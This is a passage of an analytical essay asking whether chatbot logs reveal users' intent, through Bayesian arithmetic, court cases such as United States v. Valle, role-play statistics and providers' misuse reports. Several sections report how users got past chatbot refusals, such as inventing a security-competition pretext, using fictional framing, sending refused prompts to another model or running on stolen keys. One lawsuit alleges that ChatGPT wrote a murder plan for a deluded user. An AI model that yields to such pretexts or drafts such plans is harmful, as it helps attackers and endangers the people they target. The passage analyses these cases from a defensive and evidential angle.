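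Police also learned that Zhou had been sending the woman anonymous texts, such as "Cant wait to smell you", evidence that his interest in her extended beyond the chats. He pleaded guilty to stalking and making electronic threats, and the court sentenced him to eight years of probation. Neither charge required a court to decide whether he would have carried out the plan.

### Cases chosen after the crime

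These cases are vivid partly because police usually read a log when they already suspect its owner, and reporters write about the logs that contain something striking. The cases therefore provide very little evidence of how often harmless people write similar text, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

Suppose that 40 of 100 convicted arsonists had asked a chatbot for pictures of fires. If one in 1,000 other users had also done so, the requests would be 400 times as common among the arsonists and would be strong evidence. If one in five had, because many people enjoy dramatic pictures, the requests would be only twice as common among the arsonists. Either case would fit the same court files, because the files cover only the arsonists.

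A murderer who asks a chatbot only for recipes and spreadsheet help will not appear in a count of cases that cite chat logs, so the 12 cases can't show what share of offenders reveal anything to a chatbot.

This objection applies only partly to Zhou's case, because OpenAI reported the conversations before police had found any attack. But the company chose to report them because they were alarming. If police visit ten people after such reports and charge one, only that one will appear in court records. The detectives' visit to the Catalano family is known mainly because Michele Catalano wrote about it.

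Selection also happens within a single log. Rinderknecht had more than 8,000 interactions with ChatGPT, and investigators went through them knowing that they were looking for an arsonist. Suppose that any one interaction of an innocent user has a 1 in 2,000 chance of sounding sinister after a fire, because it mentions flames, revenge or blame. A log of 8,000 would then contain four such lines on average. If they occurred independently, the chance of finding at least one would be:

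1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^8,000 ≈ 0.98

An investigator would therefore find something suspicious in about 98% of innocent logs of that length. In practice such lines cluster, since someone who asks for one picture of a burning city may well ask for more. Rinderknecht's image requests were too numerous to be stray lines, but an interest in disaster and inequality could explain them even if he had no plan to start a fire. Nordskog similarly accused the investigators of confirmation bias and of reading information "in a very sinister way".

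Chat logs can still be useful in court despite this objection. By the time a jury reads them in an arson case, location data and other evidence may already have narrowed the suspects to a handful of people. A line that would be useless for screening millions of users can help the jury choose between two suspects. But a dozen successful prosecutions don't show that such text can identify dangerous people among all users.

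Researchers could measure the missing half of the ratio. They could mix chat logs from a random sample of users with logs from people later convicted of a crime, then ask readers who don't know which are which to mark anything that suggests a plan to commit that crime. Repeating this with search histories would show whether chats or searches mislead readers more often. Providers have the necessary data, but few users would welcome such a study.

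### Plans that a chatbot helped to make

A chat log may also contain a plan that originated with the chatbot. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a lawsuit over a North Carolina woman who came to believe that her husband was abusive and would leave her with nothing if they divorced. The suit alleges that ChatGPT fueled these delusions and then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him and get away with it.

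If that is true, the end of the log would make the woman look like a determined killer with a motive and a set of steps, even though the chatbot would have written the steps and strengthened the motive. An investigator who read only the last few pages, or only a summary, could easily attribute both to her.

Other legal actions make related claims about ChatGPT's influence. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave "significant advice" to the man suspected of a mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has said it was not responsible for that attack. Families of victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have also sued the company. Advice on how to carry out an attack supports the objection less strongly than a delusion about a husband does, because someone who asks for advice may already intend to attack.

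The full chat log can help show whether an idea came from the user or the chatbot, since it records who raised it first. In Rinderknecht's case, ChatGPT resisted his requests for violent images and he insisted, so the wish for them was clearly his own. If ChatGPT had offered to add a burning city and he had merely accepted, as users often do with its suggestions, the same picture would be much weaker evidence of his state of mind. Lawyers who show a jury only the user's prompts leave out the chatbot's replies, which could reveal its influence.

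In criminal law, where a plan came from often matters less than whether the defendant adopted it. A person who purposely kills someone generally has the required state of mind even if a friend suggested the killing, and the same would ordinarily be true if a chatbot suggested it. The woman's log might therefore be good evidence of what she intended by the end, especially if she had started to follow the steps, but it would be poor evidence of what she intended when she first opened ChatGPT.

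Suppose the same woman had instead used a search engine to look up "signs of an abusive husband" and "who keeps the house in a divorce", read a few pages and called a lawyer. Her search history would contain less evidence of an intention to kill than the chat log does, perhaps because she never formed that intention.

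## Fiction and role-play

The claim that chats reveal intent depends on users writing sincerely. But people also use chatbots to write stories and play characters, and in those chats a user can type "I buried him under the orchard" without confessing or lying.

### What a storyteller commits to

Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, explained how this is possible by comparing a newspaper report with the opening of an Iris Murdoch novel, in which an army officer potters around a garden near Dublin in 1916. A reporter who makes an assertion vouches for its truth, and has to believe it and be able to support it. Murdoch uses words in their ordinary meanings but takes on none of these commitments, so she hasn't made a mistake if the officer never existed.

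On Searle's account, Murdoch pretends to make assertions, as people pretend in charades, without trying to deceive anyone. Conventions shared by writers and readers suspend the usual commitments. Searle mostly discusses assertions, but the same reasoning covers threats. "I'll kill her on Friday" normally commits the speaker to an intention, but when a character says it, the author isn't committed to it. *The force of fictional discourse* (Bergman and Franzén, 2022) contrasts this view with a rival one, on which the author uses a fictional statement to direct the reader to imagine something. On either view, the statement is not a report of what its author believes or wants.

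Searle also concluded that "no textual property, syntactical or semantic" identifies a text as fiction, because whether a text is fiction depends on what its author intended. An investigator trying to learn a user's intentions from a chat log therefore first has to determine whether the user meant to tell a story.

A prompt such as "write a scene in which a nurse poisons a patient" is a sincere request. Searle compares the text of a play to a recipe because it gives real instructions for how to pretend, and this prompt works similarly. It shows that the user wants a scene, just as Rinderknecht's prompts showed that he wanted pictures of burning cities, but it doesn't show why the user wants it. In role-play the user also performs, typing "I lock the door" as a character, much as Conan Doyle wrote as Dr. Watson. A single line from forty turns into such a game can look exactly like a confession.

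People have little reason to write fiction or role-play in a search engine. A crime novelist's search history may look sinister, but it won't contain invented threats or confessions. A chat log can contain both, along with the plot that explains them. Chat logs are therefore longer than search logs partly because they include text that is not direct evidence of intent.

### How much chatbot use is fiction or play

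Role-play makes up a small share of the use of the best-known chatbots. The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* reports that OpenAI's study classed 0.4% of ChatGPT messages as "games and role play", which included treating the chatbot as an "AI girlfriend". At ChatGPT's volume in June 2025, that would be about 10 million messages a day. Anthropic found that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Neither figure includes ordinary story writing. OpenAI's study counted that under writing, and AI News notes that Anthropic excluded it, along with role-play of fewer than four user messages.

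Fiction is much more common in the public WildChat collection. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found it in more than a third of over 500,000 English conversations, counting scripts, role-play, fan fiction and erotica as well as original stories. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) counted only requests to generate stories, which made up 10.8% of the prompts it classified. Heavy users wrote most of the fiction prompts, according to Outlook Respawn's *Study Finds AI Fiction Is Dominated by Power Users*, and one person generated thousands of variations of one piece of fan fiction. The share of users who write fiction may therefore be far below a third.

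The highest figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. In *State of AI* (2026), role-play accounted for about 52% of the text that open-weight models handled there, and programming for 15–20%. The study measured tokens, the words and word fragments that models process, so one long role-play counts for more than many short questions. It suggests that role-players favor open-weight models partly because these models filter content less.

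A Pew Research Center survey (2026) found in February that 25% of American adults used chatbots for fun or entertainment, 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 3% of adults, and 7% of those aged 18 to 29, used Character.ai, where people chat with invented characters.

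*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examined 2,468 descriptions that Character.ai users had written for their characters and found that the main uses were intimate role-play and stories in fictional settings. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) lists another motive, "violence play", which includes violent scenes that would be unsafe or impossible in real life. For these users, a violent message may be a substitute for something they have no wish to do in real life.

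People who use a chatbot for companionship, unlike those who use it for fiction, often mean what they say. Karnam and colleagues found that users who treated ChatGPT as a companion often discussed their mental health. Such conversations were less common than requests for help or advice, though their share was rising, and they were shorter at first. If companionship keeps growing, chat logs could contain more candid statements, whereas more fiction would make them longer but no easier to interpret.

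Fiction also accounts for much of the text that a filter might flag. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, 43.5% of story prompts were explicit, compared with 8.5% of WildChat prompts overall. If the two samples are comparable, stories make up about 55% of explicit prompts (0.108 × 0.435 ÷ 0.085), although they are 10.8% of all prompts.

### *United States v. Valle*

Gilberto Valle, a New York City police officer, spent many nights on a website called Dark Fetish Network. He sent other users photographs of women he knew, including his wife, and discussed kidnapping, raping, killing and eating them. His wife found the messages using spyware and contacted federal authorities. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to kidnap, and a jury convicted him in 2013. The trial judge, Paul Gardephe, then acquitted him. A federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, upheld the acquittal by two votes to one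 in *United States v. Gilberto Valle* (2015).

Corey Walsh, the lead FBI agent, reviewed thousands of Valle's emails and chats. He and other agents and prosecutors decided that Valle's conversations with 21 of 24 people were fantasy and that his conversations with the other three were real. Walsh testified that people in the fantasy chats said they were fantasizing. In the chats he considered real, they gave names, dates and details of past crimes, and said they were serious.

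The appeals court found no material difference between the "real" chats and the "fantasy" ones. Both contained photographs from Facebook, kidnapping dates, haggling over prices, claims of surveillance and talk of chloroform. In one "fantasy" chat, Valle agreed to kidnap a woman on January 27, 2012, for $4,000 and deliver her to a spot a hundred miles east of Erie. He claimed to have kept a log of when she left for the gym and came home. In many "fantasy" chats, the participants never said that they were fantasizing. One evening that July, Valle discussed kidnapping the same woman in a "real" chat and, an hour later, in a "fantasy" one.

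Parts of the "real" plans were also impossible. Valle agreed to kidnap one woman in Manhattan and another in Ohio on February 20, 2012, and to lure his wife to India or Pakistan for slaughter the same day. He described a human-sized oven and a remote cabin but owned neither. When the date for a kidnapping passed, he and his correspondents started discussing someone else.

The most serious evidence concerned a college friend in Maryland. In July 2012, Valle and a man in England who called himself Moody Blues discussed abducting and cooking her on Labor Day weekend. Valle sent him a "blueprint" with her photograph, a target date of September 2 and a list of materials. On July 20, he searched for "how to kidnap someone" and "how to chloroform a girl". Two days later he had lunch with her, and that evening he told Moody Blues she had "looked absolutely mouthwatering".

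Other facts make these events look less like preparation. Valle took his wife and baby daughter to the lunch, and he had kept in touch with the friend for years. The blueprint gave a false last name and date of birth for the friend, and when Moody Blues asked for her address, Valle pretended not to be sure of it. The prosecution had no evidence that he obtained anything on the list. Valle and Moody Blues didn't speak for a month after the lunch, and September 2 passed without any discussion of the plan.

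Judge Straub, who dissented, thought the majority had weakened the evidence by considering it piece by piece. Only the plot against the college friend had a blueprint and a meeting with the intended victim. Moody Blues had asked Valle whether he would really go through with it, and Valle had said yes and later called the kidnapping an "absolute truth". Straub thought the jury could have concluded that Valle lied because he distrusted a partner he had never met. The men dropped the plan, but a conspiracy is a crime even if the conspirators abandon it.

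The judges also disagreed about the searches. The majority accepted that searches can be evidence of intent, but held that Valle's showed only an interest in sexual violence because he made them "in a context of deep fantasy". Straub called this circular, because the jury could have used the searches to decide whether he was fantasizing. His objection is fair, but it doesn't make the searches strong evidence. Someone absorbed in a kidnapping fantasy might well look up the same things, so the likelihood ratio of the searches could be close to 1.

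Straub only had to conclude that a rational jury could find Valle guilty, not that he was guilty, so the disagreement was partly over who gets to decide. Even so, the record was unusually full, with thousands of messages and a search history. A jury found criminal intent beyond a reasonable doubt from part of that record, and two courts held that no reasonable jury could have done so.

### The correspondent who met his partners

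One of the three people in Valle's "real" chats was Michael VanHise, of New Jersey. In 2014 a jury convicted VanHise of conspiring with Christopher Asch and Richard Meltz to kidnap members of his own family, and he received seven years in prison. He argued on appeal that his case was like Valle's, but the Second Circuit rejected the comparison in *United States v. Vanhise* (2020). Asch also claimed that he had only been fantasizing, but the ruling, available on FindLaw, went against him.

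| | Valle | VanHise, Asch and Meltz |
|---|---|---|
| Identities | Screen names and email addresses | Real identities |
| Contact | Email and web chat | Email, phone calls and meetings |
| What they told each other about themselves | Many lies, such as his claim to be single | True details, such as VanHise's divorce |
| Searches | How to kidnap, tie up and chloroform someone | Asch's searches for sleeping gas and where to buy chloroform |
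| Steps offline | Lunch with an intended victim, with his family present | Asch's trip to another state to meet VanHise and look at places to dump a body |
| Result | Acquitted | Convicted |

The searches in the two cases are very similar, and so are the declarations of seriousness. VanHise had told someone online that he was "very serious about this" and wanted reality. His case differed mainly in how he and his partners dealt with each other away from the chats.

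Walsh's FBI team could not justify its sorting from the text, yet a jury found that VanHise, one of the three people the team picked out, had a genuine plot. The team may have been lucky, and his conviction rested on evidence that Valle's chats didn't contain. Still, an acquittal for lack of evidence doesn't establish that everyone in the conversation was harmless.

A chat log would lack much of the evidence that decided these cases. A chatbot has no true identity for a user to learn, and it can't meet anyone in person, as Asch did in Trenton. The Second Circuit also requires at least two people to agree for there to be a conspiracy, so a user who has discussed a kidnapping only with a chatbot presumably hasn't conspired with anyone. The log would have to show intent without the dealings between people that made VanHise's intent convincing.

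### The novelist and the attacker

Anyone reading chat logs who takes detailed plots at face value will mistake novelists for attackers. Suppose a nurse is writing a thriller about a colleague who kills patients. Over several weeks, she asks a chatbot who would be on duty at 3 a.m., how often a ward counts its drugs and how the killer might explain a death. She sets the book in her own hospital because she knows the building. Her log therefore contains a place, a method and a person with access, and it looks more suspicious as she makes the story more realistic.

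The nurse's chat log might still help her more than her search history would. Her searches would contain only the questions, while the log would also contain chapters, characters and arguments about the ending. But that helps her only if someone reads the whole log, because an extract or summary could easily include her questions and leave out the novel.

The opposite mistake is to treat an attacker as a novelist. People have used fictional framing to get answers a chatbot would otherwise refuse, but a dangerous user may not be trying to fool anyone. Searle points out that fiction can convey serious statements, and that Tolstoy's line about happy families, at the start of *Anna Karenina*, is a genuine assertion. Similarly, a man might want his former wife dead and so write story after story in which she dies. Or he might start with a fantasy and later decide to act on it, while the stories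 stay the same.

Ignoring everything that looks like fiction would protect the nurse but miss the former husband, and taking all of it seriously would do the reverse. Either mistake can do serious harm. Valle spent 20 months in detention before he was sentenced. The majority quoted another judge's view that most people with criminal fantasies probably never act on them. That view is plausible, but it is based on impression rather than measurement.

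### Clues that might separate them

The FBI's simplest test was whether people said they were fantasizing. Such statements are weak evidence because an attacker can call a plan a story, and a fantasist may insist the fantasy is real to make it more exciting.

Real names and places may be more useful signs of intent, though Searle notes that most fiction includes real things. Stories about the invented Sherlock Holmes, for example, mention the real Baker Street and Paddington Station. The value of a real name as evidence also depends on which groups are compared. If 60% of people planning to attack an acquaintance would name that person in a chat, and 3% of people writing violent stories would name someone they know, a real name would have a likelihood ratio of 20. The ratio would be 1 if the comparison were instead with fantasists on a site like Dark Fetish Network, and 60% of them also named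 people they knew.

Specific dates are also weak evidence of intent. They make a plan sound settled, but Valle named them in both groups of chats. His behavior after those dates passed was better evidence, because someone with a serious plan would probably have mentioned what went wrong. A court can consider this in hindsight, but a provider trying to prevent an attack can't wait until the date has passed to find out whether the user meant it.

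Another possible clue is how much the user cares about getting facts right. Searle determines what an author is committed to by asking what would count as a mistake. A storyteller can make up a victim's address, but a kidnapper needs the real one, and Valle filled his blueprint with false details. But some storytellers want accuracy too. Searle says that Conan Doyle would have blundered if Holmes had taken an impossible route across London, and the nurse might check every corridor in her hospital for the same reason. False details don't prove that a plan is fantasy either, because a plotter may lie to a partner, as Straub argued.

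Steps taken offline are the best of these clues, because they take time or money and can bring a plan closer to completion. They are still open to interpretation, since a novelist might visit a bank to describe its lobby. Valle was on another woman's block two days after allegedly agreeing to kidnap her, and he gave the police a false explanation, but the court found no evidence that he had watched her or her building. The absence of such steps doesn't rule out intent either, because an attacker who already owns a knife may not need to prepare.

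Most offline steps appear in a chat log only as the user's own account, which may be part of the story. Valle told people that he had watched women, logged their movements and owned equipment for the kidnappings. Someone who read only his messages would have counted all of these as steps toward a crime, though there was no evidence for most of them outside the chats.

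## False purposes and innocent wording

A storyteller pretends openly, but someone with a harmful plan may want to hide it from the chatbot and from anyone who later reads the log. They can state a false purpose or leave the purpose out. A man who wants to read his former wife's email might tell a chatbot that he has forgotten the password to his own account, or just ask how password recovery works.

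The lie leaves more evidence than the bare question because something else in the log may contradict it, such as a later prompt that includes an email address with her name in it. The bare question contains no claim to contradict, and plenty of harmless people ask it without giving a reason, so it reveals about as much in a chat log as in a search log.

### Why a respectable reason proves little

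A user who tells a chatbot "I'm a locksmith" is usually engaging in cheap talk, which is a statement that takes no effort, carries no penalty and can't be checked by the listener. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model of cheap talk, which comes from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. In the model, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends the receiver a message. The receiver then takes an action that determines how well both of them do.

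Cheap talk can be informative when the two sides want similar things. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender who shares the receiver's interests can reveal everything and be believed, but if their interests are directly opposed, messages are no more informative than babbling. Between these extremes, Sobel and Crawford showed that the sender reports only a range that contains the truth. For example, a runner who wants a slightly harder training plan than a chatbot would choose has a reason to exaggerate, so the chatbot shouldn't rely on an exact race time. But it can put some weight on a choice between "beginner" and "experienced", because most beginners who claimed to be experienced would get a plan that was far too hard for them.

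A burglar has reason to deceive a chatbot designed to prevent burglary. Suppose the chatbot explains how to open a certain lock to anyone who claims to be a locksmith, and refuses everyone else. Locksmiths and burglars can both get the answer by making the claim, and burglars face no penalty for lying. Both will therefore make the claim, so it has a likelihood ratio of about 1. If the chatbot starts to require a different sentence, burglars can learn that one too.

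This argument doesn't hold when one group gains more than the other from giving the reason. Someone who says they are restoring an antique safe may get advice on tracing its maker and preserving its paint, which is little use to a burglar. The more a false reason changes the answer, the less useful the answer is to the liar. A detailed explanation that shapes the chatbot's help is therefore better evidence of intent than a job title, even if nobody checks either.

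Many people with harmful plans may not bother to lie. Suppose 100 of them ask a chatbot the same suspicious question, and 60 state their intent candidly while 40 give the usual innocent reason. Suppose also that one in 1,000 harmless people who ask the question writes something that sounds just as candid, perhaps as a joke, and the rest give the usual reason. People with harmful plans are then 600 times as likely as harmless people to write a candid-sounding statement (0.6 ÷ 0.001), so the logs provide strong evidence about the intent of those 60.

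The usual reason has a ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.4. It makes a user look somewhat safer, but only because it rules out the 60. It doesn't separate the other 40 from harmless users. Some of the 60 may start hiding their plans too, for instance after reading about a trial in which prosecutors used chat logs.

| Harmful users who write candidly | Ratio for a candid statement | Ratio for the usual reason |
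|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 600 | 0.4 |
| 20 of 100 | 200 | 0.8 |
| None | 0 | 1.0 |

Even when only 20 harmful users are still candid, a candid statement remains strong evidence. A provider that studies the candid statements it finds may therefore believe that its logs are as revealing as before, although the number of harmful users it misses has doubled from 40 to 80.

A search log would probably contain few of the candid statements, so the chat log is the better record for the 60 people who made them. For the 40, the chat log adds only an innocent sentence to what a search engine would have recorded, and it has no record of clicks. If some of the 40 would have opened pages that harmless users seldom open, their search logs would have revealed more.

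### What exposed people who claimed legitimate work

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on accounts they have closed for misuse. The reports mostly concern hackers, propagandists, fraudsters and weapons developers, many of whom have more practice at concealment than someone with a grudge against their boss. These cases are therefore a hard test of whether chat logs reveal a hidden purpose.

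Several groups claimed to be doing legitimate security work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes hackers linked to China who asked Gemini about a compromised system. When Gemini refused, they said they were taking part in a security competition, and it helped them. GTIG adds that the same prompts would have been harmless coming from a real competitor. The text alone was therefore not enough to tell the hackers from real competitors.

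Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organizations. Its operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. Each task looked legitimate on its own, but the sustained activity eventually led to their detection.

Other groups revealed their intent through the material they supplied. An Iranian state-sponsored group told Gemini that it was doing university work, then asked for help with a script that contained the address of its own control server and an encryption key. This disclosure helped Google disrupt the wider campaign. A later edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), describes a Chinese group that claimed to be doing security research while asking about specific American targets.

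One user's log contained both a false purpose and evidence against it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a self-identified purchasing manager at a Moscow design bureau who was trying to buy German instruments for measuring magnetic fields. The manager said the customer would use them for civilian biomedical work, but also had Claude write briefings that described the purchasing effort to a director as a way around European trade controls.

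In these cases people revealed their intent through the work they gave the chatbot, whatever they said about its purpose. Someone might give a chatbot a malicious program and ask why it won't run, but they wouldn't paste that program into a search box. When a chatbot does part of a job, its log can contain much of the job. For users who are hiding something, this is a better reason to expect more from chat logs than any tendency to confide.

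A conversation reveals less about intent when the request looks ordinary. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that could serve harmless or harmful projects. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns of behavior instead of judging single exchanges. Sometimes the evidence came from outside the chats. In one case, the email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or other information.

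Even a large number of conversations may not reveal the purpose behind them. Anthropic found that a Chinese company had used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, these characters sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 real people. The company's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and the deception couldn't be seen in any single exchange. To recognize it, an investigator would also have needed to know what the company had told its customers.

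People can also give an innocent reason sincerely while helping a harmful project. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a fake research center that Russian operatives used to spread propaganda in Latin America. Its local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. If one of them had explained their research to a chatbot, the explanation could have been entirely true. Anthropic gives the older example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons program that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

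Like the court cases, these reports leave out the people nobody caught, so they can't show how often a hidden purpose comes out.

### Whether the careful users are the capable ones

If the 40 who hide their plans are also the most capable, the logs won't reveal the intent of the people who could do the most damage. Anthropic thinks this is often true in biology. It treats open malice as a sign that a user isn't very sophisticated, because more sophisticated users can make the same research look beneficial. This judgment comes from investigators who chose their most notable cases, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its five biology cases meant any harm.

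*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. The highest-risk users often looked ordinary in the type and number of techniques they used. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of its variation (0.28 squared).

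Using Claude to move from one computer to another inside a network was a much better sign of risk. The 54 users who did this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. As in the *Valle* case, people's actions were a more useful sign than their descriptions of themselves.

Anthropic had caught all 832 users in the study, which didn't measure how well they hid their purposes. It therefore gives no direct evidence about users who hid their purposes successfully. It does suggest that danger and technical skill are less closely linked than one might expect.

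Skilled hackers may not be good at hiding either. The Iranian group could develop its own malware, yet it revealed its server's address to Google. Leaving a purpose out of a prompt takes no skill, and a jealous husband who types only what he would have typed into a search engine may be as hard to spot as a spy. So the 40 probably include many of the professionals, along with an unknown number of amateurs who don't state their purpose.

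### When the chatbot asks for a reason

When a user gives no purpose or a doubtful one, a chatbot, unlike a traditional search engine, can refuse the request or ask what the answer is for. The user then has to explain, give up or go elsewhere. If the explanation conflicts with an earlier one, the conflict is evidence about the user's intent.

Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking user who ran a propaganda operation through a radio station in the Central African Republic and had Claude help score the staff's articles, partly on political grounds. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, the user gave it a neutral label and kept the scoring. Someone who saw only the final version would have found neutral-sounding criteria, but the full log also includes the user's earlier wording.

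A reason that appears only after a refusal is much weaker evidence of harmful intent than a reason that changes. Harmless people often leave out their reasons until something goes wrong. For example, a real competitor in a security exercise might not think to mention the exercise until the chatbot refuses. Suppose that after a refusal, 50% of harmful users and 40% of harmless ones give a reason for the first time. Harmful users are then only 1.25 times as likely as harmless ones to do so. Now suppose that among users who had already given a reason, 20% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones replace it with an incompatible one. Harmful users are then 20 times as likely to make that change.

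Judging whether two stated reasons are incompatible takes care, because both can be honest. A nurse who writes thrillers might mention her job in one prompt and her novel in the next.

People also learn from refusals what to say. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the Chinese hackers appeared to learn from the exchange in which their new story worked, and they reused it in many later requests. The first conversation contains the refused request and the change of story, but later ones may contain only the story, so someone who starts again with a new account can leave a log with much less evidence of their intent.

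Users can also take a refused request to another chatbot. Anthropic investigated a platform for life scientists whose developer had built a way to send a competitor's model the prompts that Claude would refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people may use different models at different stages of an operation. Each provider then sees only part of the record, and the contradiction may not appear in any single log.

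A chatbot's questions make lying harder. A burglar can easily claim to be a locksmith, but if the chatbot asks which tools he normally uses and who hired him, he has to invent answers that fit together. The questions are least useful against someone who has already prepared a story.

### Replacing a claim with a check

Economists contrast cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes these as two ends of a continuum. Verified-access programs move a user's claim toward the verifiable end by checking who the user is before allowing requests that the provider would otherwise block.

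Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program for security work. Guru and colleagues explain that attackers and defenders make some of the same higher-risk requests, and that the company routes these requests through the program so that defenders can keep using its models.

Suppose that 30% of the harmless people who make such requests would pass the check, compared with 2% of the harmful ones. Passing then multiplies the odds that the user is harmful by 0.02 ÷ 0.3, or about one-fifteenth. An unchecked claim to be a security professional might not change the odds at all. Not passing multiplies the odds by only 0.98 ÷ 0.7, or 1.4, because students, hobbyists and people at small firms may be unable to pass. A provider can reasonably refuse these people some kinds of help, but it shouldn't treat them as suspects.

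The case for checks is strongest in biology, where the same experiment can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic concluded that it can't reliably identify a user's intent in such highly technical work. It now considers trusted-user programs the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), a former American assistant secretary of defense also calls for limiting such tools to trusted researchers.

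Anthropic's conclusion about one researcher counts against the claim that conversations reveal intent, at least among experts. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about bird flu experiments, including study design and data analysis. Anthropic could tell from the messages that the research might produce dangerous knowledge, but it did not assert that the researcher meant harm. More conversation of the same kind might not have revealed the researcher's intent, so the company turned to information about the account and the institution.

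Checks have limits too, because it is easier to establish who someone is than what they intend. A Biopreparat scientist would have had a real laboratory and employer, and perhaps a sincere belief that the work was defensive. Attackers can also use someone else's access. Anthropic found that one political hacker had run a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, the codes that give software access to a model, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners.

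### What people do when they feel watched

Harmless people may also hide their interests. In June 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed how extensively the US National Security Agency was collecting internet data. Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, compared the volume of Google searches for 282 terms before and after the news. They found that people became less likely to search for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped immediately after the leaks, and that the longer-term trend also worsened.

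Both studies used totals, so they don't show who stopped looking. Nearly everyone who reads about terrorism is harmless, so most of those who stopped probably were too. If only harmless people become more cautious, a suspicious query becomes stronger evidence against those who still make it. In the earlier bank example, robbers were 2,000 times as likely as harmless users to ask about guards. If publicity made harmless users half as likely to ask and didn't affect robbers, that ratio would rise to 4,000. If it also made robbers a quarter as likely to ask, the ratio would fall to 1,000.

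Chatbot users can become guarded in a way that such totals would not show. Someone might send the same number of prompts on each subject but stop explaining why they are asking. The logs would then lose much of what could make them more revealing than searches.

No comparable before-and-after study of chatbot users appears to exist, even though the Palisades trials drew wide attention to chat logs in 2026. Karnam and colleagues found that personal disclosure rose, which doesn't suggest growing caution, but their participants had agreed to hand over their histories, so they were probably less worried than most users about others reading them. Providers could test for a change by measuring how often people who ask about sensitive subjects gave a reason before and after the first trial.

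## Finding the few dangerous users among many

A provider that wants to prevent violence has to search among all its users, nearly all of them harmless, and decide whose logs deserve a closer look, whereas a jury starts with a suspect. Even a detector with a low error rate will make many mistakes when the provider runs it on everyone.

### The arithmetic of a billion users

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and one in a million of them, or 1,000 people, is planning serious violence. This is the base rate, the share of all users who have a harmful plan before anyone considers what they wrote. A detector reads a year of each user's chats. It catches 90% of the people planning violence and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else:

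- true alarms: 1,000 × 0.9 = 900
- false alarms: 999,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

Only about one flagged user in 1,100 is dangerous. The others are false positives, harmless users whom a detector or reviewer marks as dangerous.

The detector's flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.001, or 900, which sounds like strong evidence. But the prior odds are 1 to 999,999, so Bayes' rule gives:

posterior odds = (1 ÷ 999,999) × 900 ≈ 1 to 1,111

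Now suppose a woman has told police that her former partner threatened to kill her, and the police put the odds that he is planning to do it at 1 to 10. The same flag on his account would raise the odds to 90 to 1, a probability of about 99%. That figure is a little too high, since innocent men who are bitter about a breakup probably write more angry prompts than the average user.

The flag would need a ratio of about a million for a user it picked out of a billion to have even odds of being dangerous. In the table, the detection rate stays at 90% while the share of harmless users flagged falls.

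| Harmless users flagged | Likelihood ratio | False alarms | Flagged users who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 112 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 1,000 | About 1 in 2 |

Catching more of the plotters would hardly help. A detector that caught all 1,000 would add only 100 true alarms to a million false ones. Its usefulness depends almost entirely on the number of false alarms, and reducing them usually means missing more of the dangerous users. The pancreatic cancer model missed 95% of cases when its false positive rate was reduced to one in 100,000. A violence detector with the same performance would find about 50 of the 1,000 plotters and flag 10,000 harmless users.

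The base rate depends on what the provider is looking for. If the provider counts anyone who plans to hit somebody, the rate might be one in 10,000 users, and one in 12 flagged users would then have such a plan. But nearly all of those plans would be much less serious than a shooting.

It also matters whether the error rate applies to each user or each message. At ChatGPT's June 2025 volume of 2.6 billion messages a day, a detector that judged every message separately and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 would have produced 26,000 false alarms a day.

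Even if chats reveal more than searches, the same arithmetic limits how much that helps in finding dangerous users. Suppose the best possible detectors had ratios of 100 for search histories and 900 for chat logs. The chat logs would be nine times as informative, but a flag from them would still be right only about once in 1,100 times, compared with about once in 10,000 for search histories.

### What a human reviewer adds

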